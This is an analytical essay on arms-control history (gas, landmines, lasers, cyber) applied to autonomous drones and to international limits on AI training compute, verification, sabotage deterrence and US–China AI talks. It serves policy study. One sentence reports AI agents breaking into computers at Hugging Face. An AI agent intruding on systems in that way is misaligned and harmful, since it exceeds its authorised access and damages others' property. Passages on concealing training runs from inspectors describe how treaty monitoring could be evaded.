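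When jamming cuts the link, the operator's screen goes blank before the drone hits anything. The recording might show the operator marking a truck and then losing the picture. That would be good evidence that a person chose a target, but not that the drone hit that target.

Even a perfect record that a human approved an attack may not show how much judgement they exercised. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing its two crew. The Patriot's computer had misclassified it as an incoming missile. The soldiers had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system. A human approved that attack, so a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented it.

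#### Investigating afterwards

Investigators could also examine the wreckage. Some drones in Ukraine trail a thin optical fibre that carries the pilot's signals, which jammers can't block. A fibre would suggest that a person could have stayed in control until the end of the attack. A drone that flew without any working link must have finished the attack by itself, but a pilot might have marked the target earlier. The wreckage may not show whether one did, especially if the explosion destroyed the drone's memory.

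Investigators would have to rely on other evidence, such as intercepted radio signals, captured control stations, written orders and the testimony of operators. If a unit launched 40 drones with two pilots, for example, investigators would have reason to suspect that some of the drones were choosing their own targets. Enough evidence of this kind could show that an army regularly let drones choose their own targets. It would seldom settle whether a person approved a particular attack, because a missing approval leaves no physical trace, unlike sarin, which a laboratory can detect in soil weeks later.

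### A stigma without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol had no inspectors either, but it still affected how governments planned for gas warfare. A stigma on attacking people without human control might work the same way. Governments would avoid admitting to such attacks, officers would hesitate to order them, and companies would not want to advertise the capability. Thousands of soldiers and engineers would know how their own side configured its drones, so a government that broke the rule on a large scale would risk a leak.

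There are small signs of such a stigma. The Kargu-2's manufacturer insisted that an operator has to press a button before it attacks, and even Russia says it favours human control. At the September meeting, India asked states to avoid "stigmatization" of emerging technologies, which makes sense only if it thinks a stigma could do some harm. But Saker was willing to tell journalists that its drone had attacked by itself, whereas no company publicly promoted the sarin used in Syria, which suggests that any stigma against autonomous weapons is weaker than the one against chemical weapons.

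The main objection is that autonomy gives a direct military advantage. If Bondar's figures are roughly right, software that takes over under jamming makes a drone about four to eight times as likely to hit its target. So far that gain comes from completing attacks that a person started. But once jamming reaches far enough to cut the radio link before the pilot has found a target, a drone that relies on that link is useful only if it can choose a target itself. Fibre-optic cables avoid this problem and keep a person in control, though they limit a drone's range and can snag or break.

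Armies also have reason to automate because a person may be too slow to approve every shot against a swarm of incoming drones. An army short of pilots gains if each one can supervise twenty drones instead of steering one. Gas did not offer comparable advantages in 1939, when it was awkward to use and the enemy could reply in kind. An army that suspects the other side of letting its drones choose their targets also has a reason to do the same, and it cannot easily check whether its suspicion is correct.

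The Red Cross's proposed rule would still allow autonomous weapons to shoot down drones and missiles, so some of the demand for faster weapons could be met without breaking it. But both armies in Ukraine also use small drones to chase individual soldiers, and those attacks depend on a radio link that the other side is trying to cut. Jamming therefore gives each army a reason to use drones that can attack people without an operator, which the rule would ban.

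## Limits on training advanced AI models

The most advanced AI models, unlike the targeting software in a drone, take thousands of expensive chips running for weeks or months to train. The chips pass huge amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjust billions of numbers in it, called weights. Engineers measure the processing power this takes, known as compute, in arithmetic operations. More compute generally produces a more capable model, so governments could limit how much anyone uses and check compliance by monitoring the hardware.

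### Why large training runs are visible

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the size at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use for comparison, does about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a single chip would need almost 8,000 years to finish the run. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 chips. With their cooling, these draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

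Few companies can supply so many chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that governments can therefore detect compute, count it and deny it to particular buyers. They cannot reliably do any of this with algorithms or training data.

Seeing a data centre doesn't reveal what its computers are doing, since climate simulations also use a lot of power. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but in data centres whose operators were not trying to evade detection. Ansari found no published figures on how often detection from power use alone raises false alarms.

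Developers can also spread a training run across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

### Six ways to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must check both that a country's declared training runs followed the rules and that it has no undeclared ones. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), early nuclear safeguards were designed around declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although every weapons programme involved was discovered or ended before it produced a bomb.

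Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Ideally, each layer could catch a violation by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they run | A state may tamper with chips it makes or holds |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted check the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
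| Sensors | Meters estimate total chip use, and trusted computers repeat parts of declared runs | Both sides need computers they trust |
| Whistleblowers | Staff can report violations confidentially | Staff may be loyal, or few may know |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other's projects | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

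The third layer resembles an audit. A developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors pick one interval, repeat the calculations on a separate computer and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. They then add up the work they have confirmed and compare it with what the data centre's chips could have done in that time.

The three layers that depend on people could start soon. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could also visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras with existing technology. Most of the technical methods would take years of research. One of the more promising would restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can run a model for users but cannot efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment.

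Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most, such as secure counters inside chips, are the least developed. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations, but the company built the counters to help engineers find faults, and a determined government could falsify their readings. Published estimates suggest that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. By then, more countries may be able to make their own advanced chips.

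The layers that rely on people can be valuable, as defectors from the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. But those defectors came forward only after many years, and an AI project might take only months.

### The draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction unless researchers first learn to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building such AI, possibly for decades.

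Their treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the maximum. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could own more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they would reach the lower threshold in 18 days and the upper one in about five years.

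Like the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the proposal includes an Executive Council, a technical body and challenge inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) also names the CWC as one of the models for its "Compute Pause Button," a system for blocking training runs above a set size.

The proposed agreement differs from the CWC in two large ways. First, the legality of a training run would depend on its size rather than its purpose, because general-purpose models have no single purpose that an inspector could check. Second, the Council would start with only the United States and China as members. If either accused the other, the CWC's rule that neither accuser nor accused may vote on a challenge inspection would leave nobody to vote.

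The low limit also makes auditing harder. The data centre with 29,000 chips can do 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, so a forbidden run of just over 10²⁴ would use about one per cent of its capacity over that period. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the operations the chips could have done.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls counting and capping AI like a weapon a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and states are competing over inputs such as chips, factories and skilled people. But the draft treaty would count chips. The institute's more damaging argument is that China is behind and gains when everyone else slows down, which gives the United States a reason to refuse the treaty. Scher and colleagues reply in effect that a lead is worthless if the winner loses control of what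 it builds. They concede that neither government is yet worried enough to sign.

### When the same result takes fewer chips

A fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, a figure from 2024 work by Anson Ho and colleagues. On that assumption, a 100-day training run that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 9,600 next year and 3,200 the year after to produce the same result. An inspector looking for sites with at least 10,000 chips would miss either of those later runs.

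Other estimates differ a good deal. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that matching a 2012 image-recognition program took 44 times less compute by 2019, an improvement by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later put the yearly factor for image recognition at about 2.5. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the yearly factor had reached about four. Ho's own range runs from less than two to more than five.

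| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after two years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (Hernandez and Brown) | 10,000 | 14 |
| 2.5 times (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 4,600 | 8 |
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 3,200 | 7 |
| 4 times (Amodei) | 1,800 | 5 |

The last column shows when the same 100-day run would fit on the 16 chips that the draft treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored. It extrapolates past trends a long way and may be too pessimistic. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT reported in 2025 that most of the measured gains came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. If so, a small hidden cluster would benefit less than average. But progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold.

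Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that governments lower the limit whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. This works only if somebody reports the improvement, and each reduction brings more small clusters under inspection. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter, and think monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

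They therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Restricting research is the weakest part of the plan because a new training method may be a page of mathematics, which raises the same difficulties as controlling hacking tools.

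### What training limits miss

Training limits do nothing about a model that already exists. The weights of a very large model fit on a portable drive, and the 16 unmonitored chips have enough memory to run a model with a trillion weights in compressed form. Scher and colleagues conclude that a limit has to take effect before anyone trains a dangerous model. Since nobody can reliably predict when that will happen, they would rather set the limit too low than too high.

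Developers can also make a finished model perform better by letting it do more calculations before it answers. Reasoning models work this way, and a government could run an existing model on more chips without starting a forbidden training run. To prevent this, inspectors would have to monitor how people use models. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside guarded, closely monitored data centres.

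That is impossible for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to copy. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, governments would have about four months after a dangerous ability first appeared in a closed model before anyone could download something similar. A training limit that applied to everyone would also stop the next generation of open models, which need large training runs too, but no government could recall the models already published.

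### Better monitoring exposes more secrets

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty the two governments signed that year did not ban underground tests.

In August 2026 Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, used this episode to argue that better monitoring could make an agreement on AI harder to reach. If the United States and China promised to declare every training run above a certain size, each would want to check the other's declarations by finding out how many chips it has, how they are connected and how busy they are. That information would also reveal how quickly the other country could expand its computing in a crisis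 and which data centres do military work.

A government that fears this kind of spying will hand over less information. The other side is then less certain that the government is complying, and opponents of the agreement at home can use that doubt to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the government's fear of spying.

Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because an AI system that finds evidence of a forbidden training run in the data can also find secrets in it. Governments also have to consider what a rival's future systems might learn from data the rival stores now. Vaynman described the basic trade-off in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). Daley adds that in AI, each attempt to solve one part of the problem can make another worse.

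His first remedy, which he calls filterability, is that monitoring equipment should pass on only what is needed to judge compliance, and the inspected country should be able to check what the equipment collected and kept. This would serve the same purpose for compute as managed access does for chemical plants. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the method works against a hostile state.

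His second proposal is to test doubts about verification before politicians can exploit them. Experts acceptable to both sides would try to defeat the monitoring under agreed conditions and publish how often they succeeded, but not the methods they used. A politician who claimed that cheating was easy would then have to address the test results.

He also wants both countries to test monitoring equipment together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, and their work later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took two decades. Rounds of testing for AI would need to be much faster. The monitoring would also have to work during training, because a report that arrived after someone had copied the finished model would come too late.

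Daley expects these measures only to slow the cycle. His agreement is also more modest than the draft treaty, since it would give each side warning of the other's large training runs without banning them. Even so, he thinks it would appeal only to governments that don't expect a small lead in AI to become permanent. A government that expected to gain lasting dominance would have no reason to warn its rival.

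### Sabotage as a deterrent

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built AI that could dominate it. The threatened state would sabotage the project, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by physically attacking data centres. If every government knows this, none has much to gain from racing ahead.

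They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. But it deters mainly by denial, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on punishment. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments build data centres far from cities and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

Critics doubt that a government would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, calls this an observability problem. Satellite images can show a rival's new data centre but not a breakthrough in its algorithms. David Abecassis, who later worked on the draft treaty, argued in April 2025 that the moment when AI starts to improve itself would come too late, and be too unclear, to serve as a red line. A government might then attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

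Sabotage may also fail, because destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere, and bombing one in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have defended deterrence as the best option available, and their case is strongest where no treaty is possible.

Like threats of sabotage, the draft treaty allows force as a last resort. If sanctions fail, Scher and colleagues would let members disrupt a forbidden project by "other means at their disposal." But members would first have agreed on a limit and looked for evidence that someone had broken it. Threats of sabotage also make inspections harder to accept, because a complete list of a country's data centres would help anyone planning to attack them.

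### What the United States and China have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argued that the talks would show Washington how far China had got and where it was vulnerable. Chinese officials who read this argument would find support for Daley's view that cooperation is also a form of spying.

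On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to China, but left export controls on chips out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Five days later, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese version of the announcement uses "AI" throughout (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American wording does not mean that the two governments are discussing the kind of system the draft treaty would ban.

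The channel still needed rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thought the September results might be close to the most that relations currently allow.

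According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent said ahead of the next summit that the dialogue should also help the two sides share ways of testing advanced models. Shared testing could be a first step towards the joint work Daley wants. But Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation," and neither the September statements nor the aims Bessent listed include a limit on training.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He then gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That wording would hardly cover a single drone strike. The Chinese state agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called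 for keeping AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

The US-Chinese understanding on human control of military AI does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The broader arms control record is also discouraging. Uppsala University (2026) counts no new arms control agreements with verified compliance in the 2000s, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

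The United States is using its control of the chip supply to compete with China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to the Hindustan Times article *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Inspectors who counted only legally imported chips inside China would therefore miss a large share of the country's advanced compute.

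The restrictions also give China a reason to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy legally because they were building their own supply, though he thought they were many years behind. If they catch up, the United States and its allies will no longer be able to track most of the world's advanced chips without China's help.

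## What separates the cases where restraint held

No government has accepted a limit on training AI models, so any forecast of how one would fare has to be based on earlier attempts to restrain other weapons. The table compares those attempts. Its entries are rough judgements, and some could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

| Case | Military usefulness | Forbidden act clear? | Use visible? | Speed of attribution | Can inspectors check? | Can the victim retaliate? | Holders | Outcome |
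|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Moderate | Yes | Yes | Immediate | No | Yes | A few powers | Held in battle, with rare exceptions |
| Gas in Ethiopia and China | High against troops without masks | Yes | Yes | Immediate | No | No | The attacker | Failed |
| Gas in the Iran–Iraq War | High | Yes | Yes | Immediate, but over two years at the UN | No | Hardly | Iraq, later Iran | Failed |
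| Gas in Syria | Moderate, mainly in sieges | Yes | Yes | Months to years | Partly | Only through outside powers | The government and the Islamic State | Failed, then attacks nearly stopped |
| Tear gas in Ukraine | Moderate | Mostly | Yes | Fast for Ukraine, no OPCW finding | Only after an attack | Yes | Almost any state | Failing |
| Biological weapons since 1945 | Low in battle | Use yes, possession less so | Not always | Years | No | Nuclear powers can | Few | Little use, secret possession |
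| Blinding lasers | Low | Yes | Yes | Probably fast | No | Yes | Almost none | Held |
| Landmines | High in defence | Yes | Yes | Varies | No, but members report their stocks | Yes, outside the treaty | Many | Mostly held among members until 2025 |
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure | High in peacetime, lower in war | Disputed | Often | Days to years | No | Strong states can | More than 30 states | Failing |
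| Spyware | High for police and spies | No | Rarely | Months, or never | No | Rarely | About 100 countries have bought it | Failing |
| Autonomous weapons | High | Not yet | The attack is, the autonomy isn't | Fast for the army, rare for a missing approval | Hardly | Yes | Many | No ban |
| AI training | Possibly very high | Yes, for a limit on size | Large runs are | Untested | Partly | By sabotage | A few companies | No limit |

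The presence of inspectors correlates poorly with restraint. The bans on gas in Europe and on blinding lasers are the clearest successes, and neither had inspectors, whereas Syria kept using gas after inspectors arrived. Iraq used gas even though its attacks were visible and the Geneva Protocol clearly forbade them, so a clear rule and visible violations are not enough either. Both still seem to help, since biological weapons, which have other drawbacks, are the only weapons in the table that stayed out of use when the rule was disputed or violations were hard to see.

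Italy used gas on Ethiopians but not on the British a few years later, and Japan used it on the Chinese but not on the Americans. These contrasts are the nearest thing to an experiment, because the weapon, the treaty and the attacking government were the same in each. The British and Americans could retaliate, but they also had gas masks, and the attackers were more likely to see them as equals, so the threat of retaliation may not be the whole explanation.

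### Vaynman and Volpe's four zones

Vaynman and Volpe ask how far the technology alone explains which agreements states can make. They code 24 technologies in 29 episodes, counting five of them twice because their character changed. Low distinguishability makes close inspection necessary and high integration makes it risky, so they combine the two scores to define four zones.

| Zone | Military use easy to distinguish? | Widely integrated? | Episodes | Typical result |
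|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Yes | No | 2 | Agreements with few technical obstacles, as on long-range missiles after 1970 |
| Detection constraint | No | No | 6 | Intrusive inspections where agreement is possible, as for nuclear technology and chemicals |
| Disclosure constraint | Yes | Yes | 16 | Checks from a distance or limited inspections, as for warships and aircraft |
| Dead zone | No | Yes | 5 | Almost no agreements, as on cyber weapons and recent drones |

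The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit ballistic missiles after the missiles became easier to distinguish from space launchers. In 1964 the two governments tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were going into hardened silos, while space launchers had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites above ground. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Satellite surveillance had also improved, but declassified intelligence estimates show that analysts were relying on the new differences between the rockets.

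Space weapons became harder to restrict as it became harder to tell them apart from civilian spacecraft. Governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 without arranging inspections, because American officials thought they could recognise such weapons on their own. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed in inspections could "create an unacceptable risk."

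Cyber weapons are in the dead zone for similar reasons, because an inspector would have to read code on networks that also hold many of a government's other secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe score 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as contradicting it. This scoring looks a little generous. They count the lack of a treaty on motor vehicles as strong support, although their summary lists no attempt to negotiate one. They score the lack of a treaty on hypersonic vehicles as neutral because states had other reasons not to want one.

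### Are chemicals in the right zone?

The chemical case is important to the theory because the CWC is one of its two main examples of intrusive inspection. Vaynman and Volpe are right that military and civilian chemicals are hard to tell apart. The nerve agent sarin and ethylene glycol, a common industrial compound, are both clear, colourless and odourless liquids. They are also right to rate civilian integration as high, since chemical plants supply nearly every industry. They rate military integration as low because armies left gas to specialised units.

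They classify this mixed score inconsistently. Three of their episodes combine low military integration with high civilian integration: chemicals, biotechnology since 1953 and airships. They group biotechnology and airships with the widely integrated technologies, but chemicals with the niche ones.

Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments care most about military secrets. An inspector in a phosgene plant learns little about tanks or aircraft, which is a reason to treat chemicals as niche, but the same is true of an inspector in a vaccine plant. The two scores alone therefore can't explain both treaties. If only military integration counts, biotechnology belongs in the same zone as chemicals, and the collapse of the biological inspection protocol in 2001 needs another explanation. If civilian integration also counts, the CWC is a working inspection system in the dead zone.

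Their account of the CWC negotiations suggests some of what is missing. Chemical companies in many countries already had to report to domestic regulators and admit their inspectors, so they could help negotiators write procedures that protected trade secrets. The Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections in 1987, after its politics had changed but with chemistry much the same as when the talks began in 1980.

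Whether inspectors can get a yes-or-no answer about compliance without seeing much else may matter more than how widely a technology has spread. Such an answer is easier to get from a chemical sample than from living cells.

#### Where AI would fall

Vaynman and Volpe did a quick coding of technologies outside their main study and rated semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely integrated. They expect the same of AI and think attempts to control its military uses will fail as a result. By that reasoning, AI training belongs in the dead zone.

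But that rating assumes a treaty would have to separate military from civilian AI. A limit on the size of training runs would apply regardless of their purpose, much as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships by tonnage. For the very largest runs, which need conspicuous data centres, this moves AI training closer to the zone that contains warships. A low limit moves it back, because someone could hide a small forbidden run among the lawful work of a big data centre. A limit on training would also stop models meant for medicine or business, whereas the naval powers could scrap battleships without losing any cargo ships.

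Autonomous weapons fit the scheme less well. Vaynman and Volpe put drones in the dead zone from 2006, as cheap civilian models were spreading. But an armed drone over a battlefield is obviously military. It is harder to tell a military drone that waits for a person to approve the attack from one that doesn't, and their variable doesn't measure that difference. An inspector who tried to tell them apart would still face both of the dead zone's problems.

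### Military value, horror and feasibility

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) first consider how governments weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horror, which can mean cruel wounds, indiscriminate killing or a threat to political stability. Military value counts most. For example, nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but far more states have been willing to give up gas.

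They add four conditions that make control feasible, because wanting it isn't enough. The rule has to be clear, armies must be able to obey it in war, states need some way to check whether others are obeying, and few states should have to agree. They also find that earlier bans make later ones easier, and that fear of retaliation in kind restrains states more than law does.

Their historical summary has 44 entries, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. It rates six as failures:

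- the medieval church's ban on crossbows
- the 1899 ban on gas shells
- the 1907 rule against bombing undefended towns
- two attempts to ban or regulate submarines
- the 1980 restrictions on landmines

Several other limits on weapons were short-lived or collapsed later. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that complete bans last better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. For example, a rule that required submarines to surface and warn merchant ships made them give up their main advantage, so crews had a strong reason to break it.

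The list makes arms control look more successful than it has been. It includes bans on things few governments wanted, such as weapons on the moon, and omits failures such as the 1964 missile freeze and the biological inspection protocol.

Scharre and Lamberth count anti-satellite weapons as an arms control success because both superpowers cancelled their programmes in the 1980s, while Vaynman and Volpe count them as a failure because the talks produced no treaty. The dead zone may therefore prevent agreements but still allow restraint.

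For AI, Scharre and Lamberth think a general ban would be as impractical as a pledge of "no industrialization" in the nineteenth century. They suggest basing bans on features that outsiders can see. If governments fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, regardless of their software. Cold War treaties did something similar by restricting whole classes of missiles, because a rule about which ones carried nuclear warheads would have been harder to verify. A ban on all small armed drones would make inspection much easier, but governments would have to give up weapons with high military value. Both armies in Ukraine rely on small armed drones, including those that people steer.

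### The Geneva Protocol and Syria

The Geneva Protocol suggests that a ban can work without inspectors, and both theories can explain why. Vaynman and Volpe point out that it covered only battlefield use, the most observable activity. Scharre and Lamberth argue that states don't need formal inspections if they can see for themselves whether others comply.

Syria is harder to explain. The CWC had a clear rule, nearly universal membership and the most developed inspection system of any ban in the table, yet Assad's forces still used gas for years after Syria joined. Scharre and Lamberth argue that he did not fear retribution. That explanation fits the years before 2017 better than the years after, since the United States and its allies struck Syria twice and reports of gas attacks nearly stopped after the second strike.

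They also write that both sides used chemical weapons extensively in the Iran–Iraq War, but the evidence supports, at most, a few small attacks by Iran. This correction strengthens their argument about reciprocity, because Iraq was attacking an enemy that could hardly retaliate in kind.

Neither theory deals much with governments that sign under pressure. Syria joined the CWC to avoid being bombed, and it could do so while still believing it needed chemical weapons.

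### The withdrawals from the landmine treaty

Landmines are a useful check because they are physical objects, so if a ban on them weakened, software couldn't be the reason. The 1997 treaty bans mines that a person sets off and allows those that only a vehicle triggers. By 2022, 164 states had joined, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines, according to Scharre and Lamberth. Vaynman and Volpe group mines with other conventional explosives, which they consider easy to distinguish from civilian products, and count the agreements on explosives as strong support for their theory.

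Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines widely in Ukraine. Ukraine told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension, and a withdrawal by a member at war doesn't take effect until the fighting ends.

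Mines had become more valuable to governments that feared an invasion and could expect the invader to use them, though they had become no harder to recognise or count. Scharre and Lamberth anticipated this in 2022. They noted that as early as 2014 Finland and Ukraine had raised the possibility of leaving the treaty, and suggested that many members had felt they were giving up weapons they weren't using.

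A government that withdraws from a treaty is openly claiming a right to the weapon, which in one respect damages a norm more than Syria's denials did. Yet the five governments that withdrew gave the required notice and said they would still observe the laws of war. Norway, which also borders Russia, said in 2025 that it would stay in the treaty.

None of the five states that abandoned the mine ban in the face of the Russian threat proposed leaving the CWC, even though Ukraine accuses Russian troops of using tear gas and chloropicrin. Gas may carry a stronger stigma than mines, or it may be less useful for holding a border, but this comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

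### What verification and deterrence contribute

Verification has worked best against the possession of weapons. Inspectors confirmed that governments had destroyed the chemical weapons they declared, and in Syria they kept a record of the gaps in the declaration until a new government opened the sites. Verification can also reassure compliant governments that others are complying. Without inspections, Soviet biologists could assume that the Americans were cheating too. But inspectors have not stopped a government determined to use gas.

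Deterrence has worked best at preventing use, mainly between opponents that could hurt each other. It helps explain why Germany did not use its nerve agents on Allied troops and why Iraq held back in 1991. It did not protect Ethiopians, Iranians or most Syrians. It also gives governments a reason to keep the weapon, as the reservations to the Geneva Protocol did.

A possession ban weakens this kind of deterrence. A state that has destroyed its gas can't reply with gas, so punishment has to come through sanctions, courts or other weapons, often from governments that were not attacked. Those governments will want evidence of who was responsible before they act, so attribution matters more after disarmament. The OPCW eventually provided such evidence for some attacks in Syria, but no international body does this for cyberattacks.

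In 2013, the threat of air strikes brought Syria into the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors then verified the destruction of the chemical weapons it declared. Probably neither the threat nor the inspections would have achieved this alone.

Where capabilities are too hard to check, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead. They accept that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. The UN's cyber norms already take this approach, and their record suggests that someone must not only see the damage but also identify the attacker convincingly and be willing to impose a serious penalty.

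### A small sample with a shared history

Twelve cases are too few to separate the effects of seven features, especially since the cases are not independent. Five of them concern gas. The Geneva Protocol added germ weapons to a ban on gas, and later treaties on both kinds of weapon built on the Protocol. Scharre and Lamberth trace these bans to a much older aversion to poison, and they think the landmine treaty helped to produce the ban on cluster munitions. If gas owes much of its stigma to that aversion, even a well-designed treaty may not attach a similar stigma to code.

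Vaynman and Volpe's larger sample has the same weakness. A single 1990 treaty limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in Europe, so several of the 16 episodes in the disclosure zone come from one negotiation.

Some features also tend to occur together. Countries that could retaliate with gas in 1939 usually had masks too, which made gas less useful against them. Since 1945, nuclear weapons have affected every confrontation between great powers, so those powers' restraint with biological weapons or cyberattacks may owe little to norms about either.

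Military usefulness is especially hard to rate, because armies that don't use a weapon never get the practice that might make it more effective. Scharre and Lamberth think armies tried gas in the First World War partly because nobody yet knew how little it would achieve, and held back in the Second because they had learned this. Governments are similarly unsure what advanced AI can do in war. They may be reluctant to limit it until they find out, and by then many could depend on it.
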